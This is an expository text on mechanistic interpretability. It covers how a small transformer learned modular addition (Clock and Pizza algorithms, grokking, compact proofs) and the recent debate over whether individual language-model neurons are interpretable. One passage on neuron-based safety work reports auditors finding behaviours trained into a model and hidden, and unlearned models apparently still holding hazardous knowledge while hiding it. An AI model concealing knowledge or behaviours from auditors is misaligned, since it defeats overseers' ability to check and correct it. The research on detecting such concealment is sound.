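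Several of these ideas reappear in research from 2025 and 2026, usually without the if-then rules. Méloux and colleagues' exhaustive search through small logic-gate networks resembles SUBSET, and the number of candidates explodes in the same way. Yavuz's separate groups of neurons that can each produce the same answer would have been described in 1993 as two rules with the same conclusion. Researchers who split a language model's weights into simple parts are again simplifying the parameters themselves, as MofN did, but without a set of textbook rules to supply the names. The main change is that researchers such as Yavuz test a description by changing the activations of the neurons it refers to, whereas Towell and Shavlik counted matching answers.

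## A small network that learned modular addition: an almost complete reading

Modular addition works like a clock. With modulus 12, 10 + 5 = 3, because five hours after ten o'clock it is three. For a modulus p, one adds two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and subtracts p if the total is p or more. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on this task with p = 113 and worked out how it computed its answers. They checked their description by examining the weights and activations and by deleting parts of the computation. It was probably the most complete reading of a trained transformer at the time. Later researchers have filled in a step it left out and disputed another.

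The network has a single layer, with four attention heads (copies of the attention mechanism that run side by side) and 512 MLP neurons. It has about 227,000 parameters, twelve times as many as NETtalk. Its input is three tokens: a, b and an equals sign. It outputs a score, or logit, for each of the 113 possible answers, and its prediction is the answer with the highest score. The numbers reach the network as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of a and b.

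### Adding by rotation

According to their reading, the network places the numbers on circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at an angle of 2πka/p. With k = 1 the numbers go round once in order, and with k = 2 each step is twice as long and they go round twice. The computation has four steps:

1. The embedding matrix, a table with a list of 128 numbers for each token, converts a and b into the cosines and sines of their angles at a few frequencies.
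2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the two angles added together, using the identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). This equals 1 when c is correct and is smaller for every other c.
4. The network adds up these scores over all the frequencies it uses.

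The network needs no separate step for subtracting p, because a full turn leads back to the same point on the circle.

Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, where the right answer is 9 − 7 = 2. On the first circle each step is 51.4°, so 5 sits at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, which is 102.9° after a full turn, the position of 2. With k = 1 and k = 2, the candidates score as follows:

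| Candidate c | Score from k = 1 | Score from k = 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The first circle alone would put the right answer ahead by only 0.38, and adding the second widens the lead to 1.60. With 113 numbers, the points are much closer together, and the nearest wrong answer on any single circle would score 0.998. Using several frequencies solves this problem because a wrong answer that is close on one circle is usually far away on another.

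### Checking the algorithm against the network

The first evidence came from a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. A list of 113 numbers can contain 56 frequencies, but only six were substantial in the embedding matrix. The rest of the network made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights leading from the MLP neurons to the scores consisted almost entirely of cosines and sines at the same five frequencies, with a remainder less than 0.55% of the size of the whole matrix.

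Most neurons were simple too. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula built from waves of a single frequency accounted for over 85% of the variation in their activations. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons' activations with the formulas' values, the loss rose by 3% and accuracy did not change. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each key frequency, accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million scores.

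In ablation tests, deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten patterns (a cosine and a sine for each frequency) that the output weights read from the MLP raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

These tests are much stricter than fidelity. But as with some of the MofN rules, the cleaned-up version does better than the real network because it leaves out something the network does. The five-frequency algorithm does not explain the missing 5% of the variance, which isn't needed for correct answers.

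### Grokking, seen from inside

The network soon got every training example right while still failing on most other pairs. Its accuracy on those pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) had first reported this kind of delayed jump in *Grokking*, also on small arithmetical datasets, and named it grokking. Someone watching only the test results would have seen an ability appear with almost no warning, which is why grokking comes up in arguments about emergent abilities in large models.

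Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could track them through training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before a visible jump. The restricted loss measures the network's error when only the key frequencies are kept in its output, so it falls as the circular algorithm becomes able to do the task alone. The excluded loss measures the error on the training examples when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network relies less on memorised answers.

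For the first 1,400 passes, the excluded loss fell along with the training loss and the restricted loss stayed high, as one would expect if the network was memorising. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the circuit was forming, so the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose, but the test loss barely moved. Between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, the network lost its memorised answers and the test loss dropped suddenly.

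Weight decay, which Hinton had used to make the family-tree network legible, seems to have driven the change, because the circular algorithm needs less total weight than a memorised table. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure, and with enough training data the delay disappeared. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a related account in which a memorising circuit competes with a more efficient general one. That account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when trained further on less data.

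The delay depends on the training method as well as the task. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in networks trained on arithmetic. Researchers still disagree about what causes grokking. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reviews several proposed mechanisms and adds another.

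The progress measures are seriously limited because they rely on hindsight. Computing the restricted loss at pass 5,000 requires knowing the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues learned from the finished network. They also could not predict when the jump would come. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that require no knowledge of the task's algebra, though they are harder to interpret in terms of an algorithm.

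*Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) points out that memorisation precedes grokking in every run, so a signal's appearing earlier is weak evidence that it causes grokking. The paper replaces an earlier version that described its signal as a causal precursor.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Other networks do the same task with a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, and others had attention fixed to weight both numbers equally. Both kinds reached perfect accuracy. Zhong and colleagues named the algorithm described above the Clock and found that the networks with fixed attention used another, which they named the Pizza.

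The Pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. In the example with modulus 7, the average of the points for 5 and 4 lies inside the circle at 231.4°, halfway between them. Doubling that angle gives 462.9°, the same total as before. All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line, much like finding which slice of a pizza the point is in. It can do this with absolute values, which ordinary MLP neurons compute easily, whereas the Clock has to multiply cosines and sines.

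A Pizza network's score for candidate c at frequency k is

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The first factor is the length of the average, which shrinks when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. The second is the Clock's score. With modulus 7, the numbers 5 and 1 are nearly opposite on the k = 1 circle, where the first factor is 0.22. On the k = 2 circle they are neighbours and it is 0.90, so using several circles compensates for small values on any one of them.

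Zhong and colleagues tested this by reducing a fixed-attention network to one circle. Its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed at particular differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it reached 91.4%, while a network with ordinary attention reached 100%. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's single-circle scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

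Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the ordinary attention a network kept. As attention increased, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. Some appeared to mix the two. Many fitted neither description neatly. Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left most of these unexplained. So trained networks, like the two handwritten ones for exclusive-or, can reach the same answers by different methods.

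### Explanations that save work in a proof

Researchers had several explanations and needed a better way to grade them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed using an explanation to prove that a network is accurate. Running the network on every possible input proves this without any understanding of how it works. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof, since it shows which cases are alike and which parts can be ignored. The proof must then assume that anything the explanation doesn't cover reduces accuracy as much as possible. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a joint test of accuracy and simplicity, in which an explanation is better if its proof is shorter and guarantees an accuracy closer to the network's true accuracy.

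Gross and colleagues tried this on an easier task than modular addition, picking the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 networks with one attention head and no MLP. The networks' method was simple. Attention to a number grew about 3.4-fold with each step up in size, so the largest number got most of the attention, and the network copied whatever it attended to. The proofs gave these average results:

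| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's main pathways separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation, to avoid checking most combinations | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one trick for combining error estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less work than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The shorter proofs lose much more, because of small irregularities in the weights that the explanation does not cover. In practice these mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all add up, and the worst case grows with every matrix they pass through. Thrun's validity intervals became too loose for a similar reason in the 1990s. A weak guarantee can therefore mean either that an explanation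 is wrong or that the leftover noise has no short description.

The test can still help decide between rival explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied it to networks that combine rearrangements of five objects, a task algebraically related to modular addition. Two earlier teams had published conflicting accounts of such networks, but Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from those accounts alone. Their own account, which drew on both, let them guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, three times faster than by checking every input. This result strongly supports their account for those networks, but the support is much weaker for the other 55%. Researchers have had to write these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the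 main obstacle to using them on larger models.

### The step that nobody had explained

The original reading also had a gap. Nanda and colleagues had shown what information entered the MLP and what came out, but not how the 512 neurons turned one into the other. Zhong and colleagues had checked the same step in Pizza networks by running all the inputs. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) observed that researchers were still treating the MLP as a black box, even in the network they supposedly understood best.

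In a Pizza network, the MLP has to double an angle, because the average of two points on a circle lies at half the sum of their angles. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron receives a wave that depends on a + b, shifted by an amount φ that varies by neuron. The neuron cuts off the negative half of the wave, which adds a component at twice the original frequency. The neuron's output weights form another wave, with a shift of 2φ. When the shifts are spread evenly around the circle, the doubled components reinforce one another and the other components cancel.

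With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral with an exact value:

∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] · cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − t)

Here ReLU is the function that replaces negative values with zero, φ runs over a full turn, s is half the angle of a + b, and t is the angle of the candidate c. The right-hand side is the score the algorithm must compute. A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral the way rectangles approximate the area under a curve, with one rectangle for each neuron.

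The approximation was off by 3% to 5% in the main network that Yip and colleagues studied. They also proved a limit on the error without running every input, but that limit was 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. A limit under 100% shows that the explanation captures something about the network. They attribute the wide gap between the measured error and the proven limit to not fully understanding how the network spaces its rectangles.

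Although this network was thought to use the Pizza algorithm, the Clock formula fitted its final scores better, explaining 98% of the variance against the Pizza formula's 86%. Someone who classified the network by its outputs alone would therefore have chosen the wrong algorithm. The Clock formula fitted better because most neurons also carry a second, weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This wave boosts the correct answer when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, where the Pizza algorithm is weak.

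### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the variety was superficial, and compared the task to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies that a number from 0 to 90 is fixed by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. A prime modulus such as 113 has no such factors, but the neurons at each frequency respond to a group of answers that are close together on that frequency's circle, and only the right answer belongs to all the groups.

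McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in transformers and plain MLPs with one to four layers. They proved that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough for the correct answer to score well above the wrong ones, and the trained networks used about that many. The template is broad enough to cover both the Clock and the Pizza, so it cannot describe exactly how either does its arithmetic. They could not explain why one-layer MLPs without a trainable embedding use every available frequency while the other networks use only a handful.

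In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of networks trained with modulus 59, as well as models that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the first layer, even the networks labelled as Clocks had the disc-shaped arrangement that comes from averaging two points. The researchers concluded that the pure Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". Zhong and colleagues had measured clear differences between the two kinds of network, so the disagreement is partly about which differences amount to a different algorithm. The newer work casts doubt on the account of how the network combines the two angles, but it does not affect Nanda and colleagues' evidence about the five frequencies or their ablations.

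*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim to completeness, a "full mechanistic interpretation" of two-layer networks. Each neuron in effect contributes a noisy signal about the answer, and most of the noise cancels when the neurons' shifts are evenly spread. This leaves a peak at the right answer and two false peaks, about half as high, at twice each input. For 5 + 4 with modulus 7, the right answer is 2 and the false peaks would be at 3 and 1.

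The paper by He and colleagues also explains why each neuron settles on one frequency. All frequencies grow at first, but the one that starts out strongest and best aligned between the input and output weights outgrows the rest. The proofs assume small starting weights and neurons that square their inputs, although the experiments used ordinary neurons.

Researchers have not fully settled why training finds these waves. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that training a single neuron does not have to produce a single frequency. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that much of the theory presupposes the waves it is meant to explain, and tries to derive them from the statistics of the training data. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the learning rule affects whether a few neurons do most of the computation or many share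 it. In Søgaard's terms, the network is now much less inference-opaque than training-opaque.

### What the known mathematics supplied

Nanda and colleagues had advantages that are rare elsewhere. They knew the right answer to all 12,769 possible questions and could run the network on every one. They also had the right coordinates. A Fourier transform reduces the entries of the embedding matrix to a few large components, although the entries have no obvious pattern when listed in order from 0 to 112. Mathematicians had long known that this transform suits addition on a circle. Trigonometry played much the same role here as the biologists' rules had for the promoter network.

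The choice of coordinates affects when a circuit seems to have formed. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* reports that signs of structure appear earlier in training when researchers examine the network in coordinates suited to its task. A researcher using other coordinates could watch the same weights and see no change.

Nanda and colleagues wrote that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their progress measures applied only to small networks on one task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that finding a Fourier circuit for modular addition does not imply that a model uses an equally clean method for language, planning or reasoning. Nobody knows of a comparable set of coordinates for predicting the next word, so people who study language models have to look for the coordinates and the algorithm at the same time.

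## The neuron that responds to cats and cars: can single neurons be read?

Neurons are the obvious parts of a language model to study first. If each neuron responded to one kind of thing, researchers could label them all and then trace how they work together. Many researchers gave up on this plan after 2020. Their best-known reason was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, one of the people who had made that neuron famous said he had misread it.

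### How one neuron became the standard example

InceptionV1 is a Google network from 2014 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The cat-and-car neuron is number 55 in layer 4e, near the end of the network. Researchers studied such neurons partly through feature visualization. They kept the weights fixed, started from an image of random noise and used backpropagation to calculate how to change each pixel to raise the neuron's activation. After many small changes, the image showed something the neuron responds to strongly.

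"Zoom In", a 2020 article by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, made 4e:55, which responds to both cats and cars, the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several inputs that seem unrelated. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had seen something similar in 1987, when they found that most of NETtalk's hidden units took part in several regularities at once, though those were spelling rules, which are much easier to relate to each other than cats and cars.

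The article also described a circuit that looked worse, in which the signal from InceptionV1's recognisable car detector seemed to spread into a set of neurons that otherwise responded to dogs. The article interpreted this as the network storing the car signal in the dog neurons, for later neurons to recover. The network's last layer seemed to consist almost entirely of such mixtures. According to Gao Yunyi's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告* (2026), a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, researchers at the time thought that people could understand only about 5% of that layer's neurons.

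Labelling neurons is pointless if they mix concepts arbitrarily, so researchers began to train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few cleaner "features", and studied those instead. The view that neurons are hard to read because they mix concepts is still common. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) call polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, a key barrier to interpreting large language models.

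### Three concepts in two neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The smallest example has two neurons and three concepts, here cat, car and tulip. The two activations are the coordinates of a point in a plane, and each concept is an arrow of length 1 from the centre. The arrows are 120° apart:

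cat = (1, 0)
car = (−0.5, 0.87)
tulip = (−0.5, −0.87)

When a picture contains several of these things, their arrows add together. To detect a concept, the next layer multiplies the two activations by the two coordinates of that concept's arrow and adds the products. A rectifier, or ReLU, then sets any negative result to zero.

| In the picture | Activations | Readout for cat, car, tulip | After the rectifier |
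| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one concept present, the readout is perfect. With two, each reduces the other to half strength, and with all three they cancel out. The scheme therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together. If each one appears independently in 1% of pictures, 99% of the pictures with any of the concepts have exactly one. If each appears in half of all pictures, only 43% do.

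Neither neuron in this example stands for one concept. The first has an activation of 1 for cats and −0.5 for both cars and tulips. Turning all three arrows by 90° would leave every readout unchanged, but the first neuron would then respond most strongly to tulips and not at all to cats. So how a neuron groups concepts would be an accident of training, and studying one neuron by itself would reveal almost nothing about the network.

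### Cammarata's second look

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, retracted this reading of InceptionV1 in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that researchers mistook several ordinary problems for superposition. One problem was their tool, feature visualization, which looks for the highest activation it can reach. Gao reports that it took shortcuts. The training photographs included so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in the images it produced, and researchers concluded that they had found neurons that detected animals.

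Cammarata's team adjusted the method so that the images it produced activated the network much as real photographs do. They looked at what suppressed each neuron most strongly (its negative pole) as well as what activated it (its positive pole). On this reading, 4e:55 detects a V shape. Besides cats and cars, it responds to the pointed faces of foxes, flames and the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

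This account is better than "cats and cars" because it also covers foxes and fireboats, which no one would have expected from the old label.

Cammarata's argument about the car circuit matters more for superposition. In the example with three arrows, storing the car is useful only because the next layer's weights pick it out again. If InceptionV1 had stored the car among the dog neurons, some later neuron should combine them to recover it, but Cammarata says none does. According to Gao, the team traced and ablated the circuit and concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera, with matching left and right sides. Their signal continues into the circuits for both cars and dogs. Cammarata adds that he never saw another such circuit and knows of no second published example.

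He also retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, using architectural improvements that other engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He found that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He repeated this with versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car. In larger versions, these split into neurons for particular kinds.

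Gao describes a harsher test, in which Cammarata cut an early layer, 3b, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All information had to pass through this layer, which put strong pressure on the network to represent several concepts in each neuron. All 10 neurons were still interpretable. One was a general detector for curves and rings, in place of ten separate detectors for curves at different angles.

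These experiments are good evidence that a shortage of neurons does not automatically produce arbitrary mixtures. They are weaker evidence about rare concepts. Curves are common in photographs, and in the example with three arrows, overlapping storage works badly for things that often occur together. A language model has to handle a huge number of names and facts that almost never appear in the same sentence, and superposition should work best for these.

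Some overlap is also unavoidable in a transformer, whatever its neurons do. The modular-addition network had 512 MLP neurons that wrote into a residual stream of 128 numbers. At most 128 directions can be perpendicular to one another in that stream, so the neurons' outputs had to overlap. Language models typically also have more neurons than residual stream dimensions. Cammarata's claim that individual neurons are legible could be right even though their outputs overlap.

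### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Many neurons still respond to things that do not look alike. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and, during training, picks up related patterns, then patterns related to those. In a language model, he found a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated.

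Gao gives a longer chain, in which a neuron for the yellow flowers of the rape plant might extend to other yellow things, then to round things, a dog in a field of flowers and finally broccoli. The idea is attractive because each step is reasonable, but a person can connect almost any two things in five reasonable steps, so an explanation of this kind needs evidence that the neuron developed that way. Cammarata has some evidence from retraining the original InceptionV1 design. He saved networks during training, followed the least legible neurons and reports that they spread to neighbouring features.

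Knowing some of a neuron's responses should help a researcher guess the others if the responses are connected, but not if they are an arbitrary mixture, as they would be under superposition.

### From 1.7% to 90%

A neuron in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model with 32 billion parameters, can have a strongly positive or a strongly negative activation, and the two may have different roles. In the essay's preliminary audits, Cammarata therefore counts these two poles separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have a single main job, though many of these also have minor related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

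Earlier figures were very low. In 2023 Cammarata started a project at OpenAI in which one language model described another's neurons, and about 1.7% of those neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. The same year, Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0.

The models, the tools and the standard all changed over those three years, so the fiftyfold increase doesn't show that neurons became fifty times more legible. The OpenAI project scored a description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations, so a neuron with one job and a clumsy description would have failed. The new estimate counts how many jobs a neuron has, which depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges in a long note. The neuron for the Titanic, for instance, responds weakly to other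 voyages and to steam engines, and an auditor who included those weak responses would give it more jobs. It also seemed to have some unrelated jobs, until he noticed that it was often predicting that the next word would be "boat". The auditing tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text.

He labels the essay "a working hypothesis" and asks readers not to rely too heavily on the score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) adds that common interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. The paper compares this to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard statistics found apparent signs of social emotion. Running the same audit on an untrained copy of Qwen3-32B would show how much of the 90% comes from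 the auditor's ability to find a theme.

### Deleting the weak activations

Other researchers had gone back to studying neurons before the essay appeared. In November 2025 the research group Transluce reported that circuits made of MLP neurons could be as sparse as those made of sparse-autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's subject-verb agreement. When a model was asked for the capital of the state containing a given city, small sets of neurons carried the step from the city to its state, and changing them changed the answer.

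Cammarata's colleagues published more systematic tests in November 2026. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model is divided into many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

The neurons in this model, as in many current language models, have two sets of input weights, one that gives a "gate" value and one that gives an "up" value. The neuron passes the gate value through a function that brings most negative values close to zero, then multiplies the result by the up value. When the gate value is positive, the neuron's activation has the same sign as the up value, which is why a neuron has two poles.

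Tigges and colleagues first asked how many activations matter. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, leaving 320 of 4,096 in each layer. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. In a model with an average loss of 2.00, the loss would rise to 2.06, and the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token would drop from 13.5% to 12.8%. Most of what a neuron contributes therefore comes from its strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%.

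They then grouped each neuron's strong activations into "modes" based on the circuits involved, meaning which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that far outweighed the rest. An exception was a neuron for Colorado that had a rare second mode for "tornado". This is a more objective way to count a neuron's functions than judging whether two passages of text seem related, though someone still has to decide how different two circuits must be to count as separate modes.

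Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A second model read a description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token. The researchers ablated the neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put the predicted values in its place. Where activations were high, this recovered 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.
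- A model used the description to write new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to rule out. If a neuron fires only on Colorado, the description "American states" would still score very well, since few random passages mention any state. A comparison with passages about Utah would expose the mistake. The fidelity scores of the 1990s had a similar weakness.

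The replacement test is harder to pass by luck, because a vague label would give the wrong activations on many tokens and the model would keep making errors. An untrained network cannot pass it either, since it has no good predictions to restore. If ablating a neuron did 100 units of damage and a replacement could repair at most 80, the descriptions would repair about 58. This result is better evidence than the 90% estimate is that the descriptions capture what neurons contribute, at least when the neurons are strongly active. Tigges and colleagues still accept that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic".

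### What a neuron adds when it fires

A neuron's meaning may also be found in its output rather than its inputs. When a neuron fires, it multiplies a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, Anthropic Fellows Program) used a tool called the J-lens to translate these vectors into words.

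Their first example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", though its inputs seem as unrelated as those of the cat-and-car neuron. An earlier automated description, based on when the neuron fires, did not mention John.

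Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so a neuron that arbitrarily combined two concepts in its output would tend to add both every time it fired with the same sign. This test should therefore detect such a neuron, but only if the J-lens translates its vector correctly.

They also tested two other common objections to studying neurons. The first was that layers represent concepts differently, so neurons' outputs can't be compared across layers. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of the model. The second was that facts are spread over many neurons. They agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but they found that those neurons generally stood for related concepts. This fits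 Yavuz's riddle experiments, in which separate groups of neurons could each produce the same answer.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested the use of neurons for safety work. Neurons chosen for what they respond to and what they output generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had trained into a model and hidden. For most of the tested methods of making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, the neurons suggested that the model still had the knowledge and had learned to hide it.

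### How many neurons a person would have to read

Even if every neuron had a good label, there might be too many labels to use. All the sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study measured how many neurons had to stay on for each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that every neuron runs on every token.

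| Dense family | Model sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold, to 286,000. Someone who spent one second on each would take more than three days to get through one token. In Lipton's terms, a model could be fairly decomposable, because its parts have intuitive explanations, and still be far from simulatable.

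The count may overstate the work needed to answer a particular question. It covers everything the model needs to keep predicting ordinary text nearly as well, including grammar, punctuation and tone. Transluce needed only about 100 neurons for subject-verb agreement, because it studied one behaviour. A researcher who wants to know why a model refused a request may never need to examine the other 285,000, but someone who wants to rule out a hidden behaviour can't ignore them as easily.

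The study also found that the original test was somewhat generous, because Tigges and colleagues left alone a "shared" expert that runs on every token. When inneratom-ai counted that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Tigges and colleagues' rule. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

Neurons in an expert can also look highly selective because the router sends them only certain tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those two models therefore came from the sorting. The researchers had not yet repeated this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

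None of this directly tests whether a neuron has a single function, because a model could need many neurons that are all easy to label. To check the 90% figure, inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study.

### Why 90% and 0.01% can both be reasonable

*Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had praised the essay and that an OpenAI researcher had called it a "major moment in scientific history". Several specialists were much less enthusiastic. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reported that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the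 essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

Neel Nanda, who led the modular-addition study and now works at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reported his view that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. In December 2025, he and seven colleagues had explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to problems on which they could measure practical progress. All three critics responded to the essay in October, before Goodfire and the Anthropic fellows published their experiments. The replacement tests have since weakened Potts's complaint about a hunch.

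Hilton's and Cammarata's figures describe different things, so they need not conflict. Cammarata estimated how many neuron poles have one main function. Hilton's figure is about how much of a model's computation anyone can explain, and it is better taken as a judgement of scale than as a measurement.

Researchers had simple formulas for about 85% of the neurons in the modular-addition network, close to Cammarata's share for Qwen3-32B, before anyone could explain how the neurons together produced the answer. Yip and colleagues later found an explanation that depended on how the neurons' shifts were spread out, which no description of a single neuron would include. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter, and says that some readers have taken his claims too far.

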